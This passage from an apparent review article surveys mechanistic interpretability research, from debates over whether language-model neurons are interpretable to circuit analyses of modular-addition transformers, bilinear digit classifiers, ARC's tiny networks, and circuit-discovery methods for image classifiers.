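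Other groups have reached similar views of these neurons, which are in a transformer's MLPs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron activates both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

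Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but not about the whole network. Linsefors argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream that connects the layers. So there is probably something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. If that is right, neurons would be the best units for explaining the MLPs, but directions would still be necessary for the residual stream.

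### The objections

Several researchers disputed how much the essay had achieved. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their reactions, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

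Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering by the end of 2025, so a better unit of analysis alone would not resolve the team's doubts. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's criticism was stronger in October than a month later, when Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Those measurements have since faced a more specific criticism. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron responses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. The test left out one MLP that processes every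 token.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that with this shared MLP included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8. Ranking all the neurons together would bring the share down to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent neatness came from the router's sorting of the tokens and not from the neurons themselves. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated that check on the model Goodfire used, or tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

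Bushnaq's point about reconstructions applies here too. A small percentage rise in loss can be equivalent to a large reduction in training, so 2.9 per cent is not obviously negligible.

A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may still fail in situations unlike the training data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone comes across it, including in such situations.

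### A named neuron and an explained decision

The dispute conflates the claim that researchers can say what a neuron responds to with the claim that they can therefore explain the network's decisions. There is now much better evidence for the first claim, at least for strong responses in recent models, but the second does not follow from it.

Suppose the V-shape neuron has a value of 3 for a car seen from the front, and each unit of this value adds 0.4, through the later layers, to both the "car" logit and the "cat" logit. The neuron's name is correct and it adds 1.2 to the "car" logit, but it doesn't change the difference between the two logits, so it doesn't explain why "car" beat "cat". The same may be true of the neurons for front-facing things, which feed both the car and the dog circuits. "Car" beat "cat" because of other neurons, and weights that affect the two logits differently.

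The number of neurons is a separate difficulty. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Accurate descriptions of all 286,000 would not explain why the model chose one word over another, because the reader would still need to know how the neurons affect one another and which could be dropped without changing that choice. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

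The connections between parts can mislead even when each part is interpretable. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe weights that link two interpretable features but are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. These weights are thought to arise because all the features share a crowded residual stream. Two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them, which someone reading the weights would mistake for part of the mechanism.

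This makes Hilton's figure and Cammarata's easier to reconcile. Hilton estimates how much of a model's workings researchers understand, while Cammarata estimates how many neuron poles have one main job. Researchers could identify the main job of most poles and still be unable to explain why the model makes a particular decision.

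## Has the decision rule of any trained network been explained in full?

Describing a large model's neurons one by one does not explain how they combine into a decision. In very small networks, researchers can follow the whole calculation from input to label, and a few of their accounts come close to meeting every requirement for a mechanistic explanation. By one demanding standard, however, researchers are confident they have fully explained only a network with 10 weights.

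### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. Clocks add hours the same way, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Each of the 113 possible answers has a logit, just as "car" and "cat" did. The researchers trained the network, which has about 227,000 weights, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

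At first the network memorised the training pairs and failed on most others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump known as grokking. By then it had to be using a general rule, which Nanda and colleagues worked out from its weights and activity.

Let p be 113, let k be a whole number, called a frequency, and let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The network first converts a into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with b. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these values to add the two angles. If we write $\theta$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\varphi$ for the angle $w_k b$, the calculation is

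$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi, \qquad \sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi.$$

The final weights turn the result back by the angle of each possible answer c and add up the frequencies, each with its own strength $\alpha_k$:

$$z_c = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1. If c is wrong by d, the cosines are $\cos(2\pi kd/p)$. With every $\alpha_k$ set to 1, the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one is

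$$\sum_k \left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi kd}{p}\right).$$

No term in this sum is negative, and a term is zero only if kd is a multiple of p, which is impossible when p is prime and k and d both lie between 1 and p − 1. The right answer therefore scores highest for every pair of inputs, even with a single frequency.

Extra frequencies make it win more clearly. The table shows the logit difference for p = 7, with totals calculated before rounding.

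| Answer is wrong by | k = 1 | k = 3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 6 | 0.377 | 1.901 | 2.277 |
| 2 or 5 | 1.223 | 0.377 | 1.599 |
| 3 or 4 | 1.901 | 1.223 | 3.123 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores only 0.377 higher than the closest wrong answers. The frequency k = 3 places neighbouring numbers far apart on its circle, so it separates the answers that k = 1 barely distinguishes. Using both frequencies raises the smallest difference to 1.599.

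For p = 113, one frequency gives a smallest difference of only about 0.0015, which a tiny error elsewhere in the network could reverse. The trained network relies on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which would give a smallest difference of 2.41 if they had equal strengths.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the functions they thought those parts computed, and measured how the loss changed. The first row shows the original network, and a lower loss is better.

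| Change to the network | Loss, in hundred-millionths |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| 433 of the 512 MLP neurons replaced by formulas | 24.8 |
| Logits replaced by the cosine formula | 4.7 |
| All but the five frequencies removed from the logits | 7.2 |
| MLP activity limited to the 10 directions for the five frequencies | 11.9 |
| Those 10 directions removed from MLP activity | 527 million |

Removing the 10 directions, which carry one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, made the network perform worse than uniform guessing. Removing any one of the frequencies from the logits also clearly harmed its performance. These results are stronger evidence than a good fit alone because they show that the network depends on the parts described in the explanation and on little else.

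The account also helped to explain the sudden jump in accuracy. Throughout training, the researchers tracked the network's performance using only the five frequencies, and its performance on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. These measurements showed that the circular mechanism was already forming between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. The jump came later, when a training penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

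Some details are still missing. The cosine formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the logits and performs better than the network, so it isn't an exact copy. The formulas that researchers fitted to the outputs of the 433 neurons don't show exactly how ReLUs come to approximate products, and the other 79 neurons fit the pattern less well. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still describes fully understanding how transformers do modular addition as challenging, especially in theory.

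### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. It needs multiplication, which attention can provide. When they held the attention weights constant, the network learned a different method, which they called the "Pizza".

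The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees, so their midpoint lies at 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, the correct answer for 8 + 6 on the clock. The numbers 3 and 11 also add up to 2. Their midpoint lies at 30 degrees, on the same line through the centre as the first midpoint, and doubling gives 60 degrees again.

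A network can double an angle t approximately without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLUs make an absolute value: $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For one frequency, the resulting logit is

$$z_c = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, as 1 and 7 are on a clock face. With p = 7 and k = 1, it can fall to 0.223, which cuts the smallest logit difference from 0.377 to 0.084. The network makes up for this by using several circles. It got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

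For single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent, so a wrong account can fit fairly well. The gradients also distinguished the two methods. The Pizza formula is symmetric in a and b, so the gradients with respect to them should match. Their similarity was 99 per cent in this network but 33 per cent in one that used the Clock. A simple heat map displays these same gradients, which were useful here because the researchers had two complete algorithms that predicted different values for them.

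Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks, varying their width and how much they could use attention. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in circles by a strict criterion. With two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those methods for later study. So an explanation of how one network does modular addition may be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

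### Splitting a digit classifier into pictures

For images, the ReLU is a major obstacle to reading the weights, because which neurons are on changes from picture to picture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replaced it with multiplication. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit u computes two weighted sums of the input x and multiplies them. If $P_{cu}$ is the weight from unit u to class c, the class's logit is

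$$z_c = \sum_u P_{cu}(w_u\cdot x)(v_u\cdot x) = x^{\mathsf T} Q_c\, x, \qquad Q_c = \sum_u P_{cu}\, w_u v_u^{\mathsf T}.$$

$Q_c$ is a square table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the amount that the product $x_i x_j$ adds to the logit. Since $x_i x_j$ equals $x_j x_i$, we can replace each pair of mirrored entries with their average, which makes the table symmetric and leaves every output unchanged. The spectral theorem of linear algebra then allows us to write

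$$z_c = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each $e_i$ is an eigenvector, a pattern of positive and negative values that we can view as a picture. The network in effect measures how well the input matches each pattern, squares the result, multiplies it by the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ and adds up the terms. Patterns with positive eigenvalues raise the class's score, and those with negative eigenvalues lower it.

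Suppose a single unit multiplies the two pixels of a tiny picture, so that the output is $x_1x_2$. For black-and-white pictures, this gives the same outputs as network A, which checked whether both pixels were on. The symmetric table has 0 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and splitting it gives

$$x_1x_2 = 0.5\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - 0.5\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

The first pattern is the brightness of the two pixels together, and the second is the difference between them. At (1, 1), the terms are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. At (1, 0), they are 0.25 and −0.25, so the output is 0. Total brightness is evidence for "both on", and any difference between the pixels is evidence against it, which is visible in the split but not in the product.

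The same method gives the decision boundary. The logit difference between classes a and b is $x^{\mathsf T}(Q_a - Q_b)x$, so one quadratic equation describes the entire boundary between them. The eigenvectors of $Q_a - Q_b$ are the evidence for one class over the other.

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one such layer on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Each class had up to 512 eigenvectors, but only a few had large eigenvalues, and keeping only a handful lowered digit accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two to the lower part of the digit. One negative pattern responded to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke. For trousers, a strong pattern responded to the gap between the legs. The strongest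 patterns were similar when the researchers retrained the network.

These patterns can explain individual decisions. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network labelled it correctly because the negative patterns lowered the logit for 5 much less than those for 6 and 8. A heat map of the logit for 5 alone would not have shown this.

In another experiment, the researchers knew the rule in advance. They trained a bilinear network to label a digit "true" if it resembles one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. When they decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" logits, they found one large eigenvalue, whose pattern was enough to do the task. The network squares the input's match with this pattern, so both the picture and its negative count as "true". A learned constant supplies the threshold. The researchers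 worked all this out from the weights alone.

They also used the patterns to predict which changes to a picture would cause errors. For a chosen digit, they calculated a mask, a faint image that could be added to any input, without training the mask or running the network. The mask was designed to match one of the digit's patterns strongly and leave its other main patterns unaffected. Adding the masks lowered accuracy much more than adding the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network often classified the altered pictures as the chosen digit. A mask for 3 did not look like a 3. Masks confined to the outer edge of the picture, where digits almost never reach, also worked on a network trained without protection against overfitting.

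The split into eigenvectors is exact, but interpreting a pattern as "the top stroke" is a judgement. An eigenvector also isn't guaranteed to represent a single feature, because the theorem makes the eigenvectors for a class lie at right angles to one another, and real features need not. The method also needs to start from a meaningful output, such as a class. For the inner layers of deeper networks, Pearce and colleagues had to get these outputs from sparse autoencoders, which makes the method depend on data again.

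Small language models with bilinear layers needed about 6 per cent more data to match a standard design, but performed almost as well when trained for the same time. The researchers therefore suggest using these layers in large models too. However, a stack of them would not have the simple quadratic form that makes the digit classifier readable.

### Using an explanation to prove something

An explanation that passes every test might still fail on an untested input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore used explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. The proof must assume the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation does not cover. A faithful explanation leaves little need for such assumptions, so the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy, and it also reduces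 the number of cases to check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that such proofs can test explanations obtained by any other method.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by 3.44. In the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 therefore gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or about 53 per cent of the attention. In 40, 38, 38, 38, it gets about 80 per cent.

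The simplest proof consists of running the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter one uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. To show that the network is right on 40, 12, 31, 7, we need only check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 40, 12, 12, 7 and 40, 31, 31, 7. Even shorter proofs rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, so all sufficiently small numbers can be handled together. The table gives the average guarantee and rounded figures for the computation each proof requires. The last column gives the number of values that someone who accepts the proof's assumptions would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour.

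| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, per cent | Arithmetic operations | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9 | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3 | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also treat small numbers together | 70.2 | 2 million | 8,000 |

The guarantees get weaker as the proofs get shorter because the explanation isn't perfectly accurate. For proofs of the same length, understanding the network better strengthens the guarantee. A proof that finds the worst case for two parts of the network separately may use different values for a number they share. The researchers knew which parts hardly vary with some of their inputs, and used this to rearrange the sums before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee in the last row falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent for a proof of about the same length.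 The guarantees also tended to be stronger for networks in which attention followed the simple size rule more closely.

The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Gross and colleagues could replace the final product with a simple pattern with only a small error. Replacing each table separately would have shortened the proof, and each of these replacements was also nearly right. But they had no explanation for how the errors combine, so they had to assume that the errors reinforce one another at every step. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

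For example, suppose 100 errors, each of size 0.01, are added together. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 0.1, but it can be as large as 1. Over three such steps in a row, the worst case can be 1,000 times the typical one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about the typical case.

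### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Jacob Hilton works, has pursued such arguments, and in January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for testing them. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and each performs a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC asks for an explanation that yields an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. A practical goal is to match the precision of random testing for the same amount of computing. Full understanding also requires that the explanation's total surprise, measured in bits, be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. The total includes surprise from every check in the explanation that could have come out differently and from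 any part of the accuracy that the explanation fails to predict.

The network with 10 weights reads two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and has to pick the position of the smaller one. ARC also built an ideal version by hand, which is simple enough to follow completely. After reading $x_0$, its two hidden units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), which together preserve the number and its sign. After reading $x_1$, they hold

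$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1).$$

The logit for the first position is $h_1 - h_2 = x_1 - x_0$, and the logit for the second is its negative. For the inputs 3 and 5, the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. The decision boundary is the line $x_0 = x_1$, and the network always picks the correct position.

The trained version has almost the same boundary. ARC divided the inputs into six regions in which the logit difference is a weighted difference of the two numbers. The boundary can't cross four of these regions. In the other two, the weights for the two numbers differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the boundary tilts slightly away from the correct line. The wedges between the two lines contain about 1 in 13,000 inputs, which closely matches the measured error rate. The whole explanation came to about 40 bits of surprise,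 and ARC considers it plausible that training used as many bits.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy, per cent | ARC's view of its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99 | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5 | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 | incomplete |

The network with 432 weights has too many regions to go through one by one, so ARC looked for features in its 16 hidden neurons instead, and understood five of the neurons. One approximately holds the largest number before the latest one, and others compare the latest number with a maximum that leaves out one earlier number. These features suggested a way to do the task, and ARC used it to build a network by hand that reached 99 per cent accuracy. But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. The trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected,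 and the approximations leave errors that grow as the analysis continues.

*Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described models of this size as uninterpreted and called even matching random testing surprisingly difficult. For wide networks with random weights, however, the estimates in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* clearly beat random testing. The method follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs, and it can use the fact that random errors tend to cancel. ARC is still working on extending it to trained networks, whose weights are not simply random.

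Nanda and colleagues explained a network with about 227,000 weights, while ARC has not managed to explain one with 432, because their standards and tasks differ. ARC's standard requires an estimate of accuracy from the weights alone. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to neurons and checked the loss, which does not produce such an estimate. Their task, modular addition, also has a neat mathematical solution that repeats across the whole network, so a few formulas describe hundreds of neurons.

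### Known tasks, small networks, convenient designs

In all the successful cases, researchers knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the trigonometric identities because mathematicians already knew them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other operations from group theory, but notes that the Fourier method is specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicts that exact analysis will be harder for other modular operations, because some have no known formula to look for.

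A simple rule behind the labels may not help if the network has learned something else. Stephen Casper set two challenges to recover a hidden rule from a network. The first used the rule about the picture of a 1, which two researchers recovered from a convolutional network before Pearce and colleagues used it. The second hid a rule in a transformer. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, the same two researchers did not write down that rule but made a strong case that doing so would be impractical.

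The networks were small enough for their explanations to be checked. Nanda and colleagues could run all 12,769 sums, and Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because an exhaustive proof for longer lists would have taken too much computation. The designs also made the networks easier to analyse. Both groups left out layer normalisation, the rescaling step in ordinary transformers, and Gross and colleagues left out the MLP as well. Pearce and colleagues' image networks had a single bilinear layer.

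A known task, a tiny size and a simple design don't guarantee success, since ARC's network with 432 weights has them and still hasn't been fully explained. A photograph classifier lacks all three. Nobody can write down the correct rule for telling cars from cats, so researchers have no formula to look for in the weights and no way to check an explanation against every possible picture.

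## Can the parts behind one class be found in a large image model?

Researchers who study large image classifiers have no known rule to look for, so they usually pick one class and look for the parts of the network that produce its score, rather than attempt a full account. Reading ten curve detectors by hand took months, so newer methods use a program to do the search. In these methods, a circuit is the set of parts or connections that the program keeps.

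### One heat map per channel

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a heat map into one map for each channel. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the source tags on the horse photographs. In that method, if unit i contributes $z_{ij}$ to the total $z_j$ of unit j, and j holds a share $R_j$ of the class's score, then i receives

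$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

In the photograph of the car, the car logit of 4.0 consisted of 3.0 from "wheel" and 1.0 from "window". The ordinary method sends both shares back to the pixels, where they mix. Concept relevance propagation sets every share in the chosen layer to zero except one, then sends the remaining share back to the pixels in the same way. If only the wheel's share is kept, the scores in the map add up to 3.0. The scores in the window's map add up to 1.0, and adding the two maps gives the ordinary map.

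Each map shows where in the image a channel's evidence lies, and the pictures that most strongly activate the channel suggest what it responds to. But the shares still break down only the car logit, so the window counts as evidence for "car" even though it favours "cat".

The pictures are also a poor guide when a channel is polysemantic. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such a channel's roles. They took the 100 pictures that excited the channel most, calculated how much each channel in the layer below contributed in each picture, and sorted the pictures into two groups so that contributions were similar within each group. One channel's pictures split into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipsticks and boars. They treat each group as a "virtual" neuron with its own circuit.

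As measured by CLIP, the pictures within a group were more alike than when they were sorted by activity in the channel's own layer. No people took part in the evaluation. The sorting algorithm returns two groups for every channel, even one that responds only to lines, so the groups suggest two roles only when they lie far apart. The method could help settle the argument over the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. If that neuron detects V shapes, as Cammarata now argues, pictures of cats and cars should excite it through largely the same lower channels.

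### Chains of channels

Other methods follow a concept through several layers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) describes two that compete with its own. The Visual Concept Connectome (Kowal and colleagues, 2024) breaks the pictures of one class down into directions in each layer and measures how strongly directions in different layers are connected. These directions do not correspond to particular parts of the network. Rajaram and colleagues (2024) start from a few example pictures and score the links between channels by multiplying activity by gradients, which gives one circuit for whatever the examples have in common.

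Kwon and colleagues build many circuits from a single photograph. They start from each channel whose value for that photograph is in the top 1 per cent of its values across all pictures. They set one of these channels to zero and record which channels in the next layer fall most. They keep a link between two channels if the fall is unusually large and the pictures that activate each channel most strongly overlap more than average. They then repeat this from the newly linked channels until no more links qualify. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

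To test the circuits in ResNet-50, the researchers removed their neurons and measured the effect on the average logit for 100 photographs.

| Neurons removed | Average logit |
|---|---|
| None | 17.17 |
| The circuits | 6.41 |
| As many neurons outside the circuits | 16.12 |
| As many random neurons | 15.66 |

The comparison favours the circuits because they start from channels that are unusually active for the photograph. Switching off active channels would do more damage than switching off less active ones, even if the links between them were meaningless. Removing equally active channels from outside the circuits would be a fairer control. The other classes' logits may also have fallen, in which case the predicted label might not have changed.

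One example does compare two classes. ResNet-50 had mislabelled an image of a schipperke, a small black dog, as "soccer ball". Switching off a circuit that responded to soccer balls raised the logit for "schipperke", as did amplifying a circuit for black, dog-like things.

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, connect a minimal region of the picture to a graph of channels. They train a small network to mask as much of the picture as possible while keeping the classifier's label and internal activity close to the original. For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss dog breed, about 5 per cent of the pixels were enough to keep the label, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The researchers then run the masked picture through the classifier and graph its most active channels. They score each link by summing the absolute values of its weights and multiplying the sum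 by the sending channel's activity.

These scores leave out the signs and positions of the weights, which mattered most in the circuits that researchers read by hand. The two invented car neurons differed only in the signs of their weights, so the graph would show the same links for both, even though one responded as strongly to a heap of scrap as to a car.

### Painting out the object

A set of channels also does not show which route information takes between them. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for connections instead, using a method called Vi-CD (visual circuit discovery). They applied it to ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

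The researchers first describe the network as a graph whose nodes are the input, each attention head, each MLP, and the logits. The residual stream connects each node to every later one. To limit the number of connections, they have all the heads in a layer share their incoming connections. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads then has about 2,000 connections.

Next, they need pairs of pictures. For each class, they take 128 photographs that the network labels correctly, plus a copy of each in which software has cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible background. Let $x$ be the photograph, $\tilde x$ the copy, and $r_u(x)$ the output of part u on the photograph. Because part v reads a sum, the program can replace a single term in it:

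$$\text{input}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Connections outside the circuit still carry activity, but it comes from the picture without the object.

The program starts with every connection in the circuit and tests them one at a time. If replacing a connection's activity changes the score by less than a set threshold, the program permanently removes that connection. Suppose three parts feed the car logit directly, and the threshold is 0.1.

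| Part | Adds with the car present | Adds with the car painted out | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Head 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| MLP | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Only the connection from head 1 remains. The circuit gives a logit of 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.45 = 3.45, close to the original 3.5. Head 2 adds twice as much as the MLP, but it adds the same amount with or without the car, perhaps because it responds to the road.

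Żukowska and colleagues want this result because they are looking for the pathways that handle the object and not the background. But it also means that a circuit for "horse" would miss a source tag in the corner of the photograph, even if the classifier relied on it. The tag is present in both versions of the picture, so the circuit would exclude the connections that carry it. The circuit would still pass its accuracy test, because those connections would still carry the tag from outside the circuit.

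In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections, or about 200 by the count above, kept nearly all of the accuracy on their class. The best competing method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of testing it, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Vi-CD's circuits in OpenCLIP were also small and accurate, with thresholds chosen to preserve more than 80 per cent of performance.

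Related classes had similar circuits. The Pembroke corgi circuit shared far more connections with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the "revolver" circuit. As a practical test, the researchers searched OpenCLIP for the circuit through which misleading text changes the model's classification, as the paper label on the apple did. Suppressing the text-related activity along that circuit cut the success rate of large text from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Suppressing activity along random connections had much less effect.

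When the researchers repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, they got a different circuit. They measured similarity as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, and found values of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of equal size would share 75 to 89 per cent of their connections at those values. Connections from attention heads changed most between runs, and circuits found using more photographs were more similar. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network, and suggest treating the result as a range of plausible circuits. This fits the earlier finding that many circuits can account for the same small network.

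### Circuits that survive a change of pictures

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, treat this variation as an error to remove. Their method works with any program that finds circuits. It deletes each picture in the collection with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the program on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part enters the final circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. It stays out if it is absent from more than that share. The method abstains on the remaining parts, which are also left out of the circuit.

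The result comes with a guarantee about how many pictures someone could add, remove or replace:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and $p_{\text{del}}$ = 0.9, this is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the guarantee covers five edits.

Replacing five pictures makes no difference to a run that deletes all five, which happens with probability $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. At most 41 per cent of runs can therefore change, so a part that appeared in more than 95 per cent of runs must still appear in more than 54 per cent, which is a majority. With six replacements, this lower limit falls to about 48 per cent. The formula comes from requiring the limit, $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})$, to be at least 0.5.

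This argument guarantees that the part keeps its majority, but not that it stays above 95 per cent, so the method could abstain on the part after a few edits. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the claim that the circuit "provably remains unchanged".

Guaranteeing stability against more edits also requires deleting more pictures, which leaves fewer for each run. With 50 pictures per class, deleting 90 per cent leaves about five. For most of their image experiments, Anani and colleagues deleted 60 per cent, which leaves about 20 pictures and guarantees stability against a single edit. With 1,000 pictures per class, they could guarantee stability against 59 edits and still get better circuits than the standard method.

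They compared certified circuits with ordinary ones in ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The ordinary method scores each channel's relevance to the class and keeps the highest-scoring channels. To test a circuit, they set all other channels to zero and counted how often the network predicted the circuit's class. The table shows these percentages, with each type of circuit at its best size.

| Test pictures | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
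|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| Blurred ImageNet pictures | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| Unfamiliar settings and poses | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| Photographs selected to fool classifiers | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| Things outside ImageNet's classes | 81 | 93 | 98 |

On ImageNet, the best certified circuits used about 34 per cent of the channels, while the best ordinary ones used 70 per cent. Many channels in an ordinary circuit were included because of the particular pictures the researchers had used. For "digital watch", the channels missing from the certified circuit mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that appear alongside watches. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did less well, so the strict threshold accounts for part of the gain.

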